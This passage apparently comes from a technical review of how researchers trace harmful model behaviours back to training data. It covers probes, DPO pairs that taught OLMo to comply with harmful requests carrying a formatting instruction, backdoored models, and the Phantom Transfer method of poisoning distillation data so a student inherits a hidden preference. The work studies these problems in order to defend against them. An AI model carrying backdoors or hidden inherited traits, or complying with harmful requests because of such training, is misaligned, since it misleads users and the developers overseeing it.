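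The vector filter still did best on real data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

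### Whether the model uses the direction

Ranking training examples by their activations along a direction can identify the data responsible for a behaviour even if the model never uses that direction. Suppose a layer's activations contain two numbers, $s$ for malicious intent and $t$ for a casual tone, and only $s$ affects the model's answers. If every malicious training example is casual and every harmless one is formal, ranking by $t$ selects the same examples as ranking by $s$. Removing those examples and retraining eliminates the malice in both cases, so the result cannot be used to determine which direction the model uses. Intervening on the trained model would distinguish them, because setting $s$ to zero would stop the malice and setting $t$ to zero would change nothing.

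The third step of the derivation makes this problem worse. Before that step, the score is $-v^\top\delta(z)$, which is zero if the later layers do not use the direction, because moving the activations along $v$ would not change the loss. The projection difference can still be large for that direction. Keeping the full matrix $J(x)J(z)^\top$ in a gradient score does not solve the problem either, because changes to shared weights can increase activity along an unused direction as a side effect.

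A grouping experiment by Kowal and colleagues shows that useful features need not come from the model under study. They grouped the examples used to fine-tune Qwen by the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a Gemma model. The features that ranked highest by Concept Influence for the revenge query concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. Removing the examples with the most influential features reduced evil more than the same procedure with influence functions. The Gemma features evidently described the text well, even though they are not components of Qwen.

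Probes also worked well in the experiment by Rosser and Lee in which half the fine-tuning documents gave reckless financial advice. They trained a probe on responses that another language model had written to show the trait strongly or avoid it. Removing the 6,000 documents the probe ranked highest cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7 to 2.7 per cent. Using a method based on activation differences instead cut it to 6.1 per cent. That was about half the rate after using EK-FAC, although EK-FAC found slightly more of the reckless documents (4,249 against 4,058). Some reckless documents evidently contribute more to misalignment than others, so counting how many a method finds is an imperfect substitute for retraining.

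In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that questions used to detect backdoored models did not help control them. They tried to switch off the hidden behaviours of 16 such models by adding vectors to their activations. A vector derived from questions that Anthropic had used to build detection probes worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger.

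A direction that does not control the model may still be useful for choosing training data. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers have to remove activity along it and see whether the trait disappears, ideally without damaging other abilities. Adding activity along the direction is a weaker test, because adding enough can produce a behaviour that the model normally produces in another way.

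### A harmful behaviour from preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model still refused many plainly harmful requests, but often complied if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 per cent of the time when the request also said "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, it refused both versions.

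To build a probe, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed in this way. For each prompt, they ran the model's responses from before and after DPO through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is the probe direction $v$. They treated each training pair in the same way, using its accepted response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, and ranked the pairs by

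$$\cos\big(v,\; \bar a(p,y^+) - \bar a(p,y^-)\big).$$

This resembles projection difference, but the subtraction has a better justification here. At the start of DPO, the direction in which a pair pushes the parameters is

$$-\nabla L = \frac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+\mid p) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y^-\mid p)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The rejected response is part of the training loss, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the model's own response is not. It is still an approximation to replace these parameter gradients with activations.

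In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected response refused, while the lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. The researchers removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint, which reduced the rate of harmful responses to 120 test prompts by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 per cent, with a small loss on a maths benchmark. Like rewriting examples, swapping labels adds training against the behaviour as well as removing training for it, so the larger effect is not evidence of a better ranking.

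The researchers compared the probe with two other methods. One was LESS, which compares gradients after rescaling them as Adam does and projecting them to 8,192 numbers. The other was a language model that rated the toxicity of each response. The probe did best when the researchers filtered or swapped 30,000 pairs. Both other methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, so these methods may have been more accurate at the very top of the ranking.

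Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which required generating and rating about 3.2 million responses to 8,000 candidate prompts. The probe and LESS both used these prompts, but the toxicity ratings did not need them. LESS is a rough form of gradient attribution, computed here from a small set of added weights trained on 5 per cent of the data. The comparison suggests that the probe was the better practical choice for this dataset, but it does not show that activations are more accurate than influence scores with a full curvature correction.

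Goodfire also added the direction to the activations of the pre-DPO checkpoint. The model then complied with more harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. The direction can therefore produce the same unusual pattern, which a general toxicity direction probably would not. This is much stronger evidence than a good ranking alone. However, the experiment used the model before it had learned the behaviour, and DPO may have changed the weights to produce the same pattern through a different mechanism. Removing the direction from the final model would test that.

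An even cruder intervention, removing every pair that involved any of four language models, worked better than either filtering or swapping and reduced harmful responses by 84 per cent. Twenty models had written the responses in the DPO data, and the researchers chose the four whose accepted responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. The four differed between ranking methods, and the best set came from a version of the probe that compared a pair with each of the 150 prompts separately and kept the highest similarity. The average direction may have missed some of the ways the data produced the behaviour.

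### Traits spread thinly across distillation data

All of these methods start from a known trait. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) argues that scoring single documents is also the wrong approach for fine-tuning, because models often learn broad concepts that many examples share. The method breaks the training documents' gradients into a shared set of components, so that each document's gradient is a combination of a few of them. It doesn't need a query, so a component may reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

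Such methods matter most in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's responses. The student can inherit the teacher's traits even after developers remove every response that obviously shows them. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied this with Phantom Transfer, a set of paired poisoned and clean responses. For the poisoned responses, the teacher answers ordinary questions under instructions to like some entity, and a filter removes open references to that entity. A student trained on these responses comes to like the entity too.

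Rosser and colleagues introduced GradDiff, which searches for the trait without using the entity's identity. The methods' names suggest that GradDiff compares gradients and its rival, ActDiff, compares activations. Comparing whole datasets can reveal a trait that isn't evident in any single response, because averaging over thousands of pairs reduces noise, as pooling scores by topic does.

Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, gives some of the results of the experiment, which used 4,000 poisoned responses for each comparison and Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. GradDiff found features labelled British spelling for the UK, devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Ronald Reagan and Soviet history for Stalin. The labels on ActDiff's features were less clearly related to the entities.

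These labels would help a developer guess what was wrong with the data, but they describe themes rather than the trait. British spelling, for example, may appear in the teacher's answers because the teacher likes the UK. The student could learn the spelling and the liking through different directions, in which case finding the direction for spelling would not explain the liking.

The study also compared ways to choose which poisoned documents to replace with their clean twins. According to Barlark, replacing 1 per cent of the documents, chosen by a new method called SwapMagic, cut the rate at which the student mentioned the entity from 63 to 31 per cent. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the documents were chosen with MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through the training run, to 54 per cent with a language-model judge, and to 61 per cent with random choice.

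In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced half of a clean dataset with poisoned twins. The mention rate was 66 per cent when SwapMagic selected the twins, 9 per cent with MAGIC, 5 per cent with the judge and zero with random selection. If these figures are right, the trait is hard to see in any one document but spread very unevenly across them, since two datasets with the same share of poisoned responses can have very different effects. The researchers describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, and developers rarely have a clean twin for every suspicious response.

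*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) takes another unsupervised approach, which relies on traits transferring more consistently across datasets than capabilities do. The method can miss a trait that different datasets transfer in very different ways, and it may mix a trait with a capability if the two always vary together. The paper states that the method does not guarantee that the direction it finds represents a trait.
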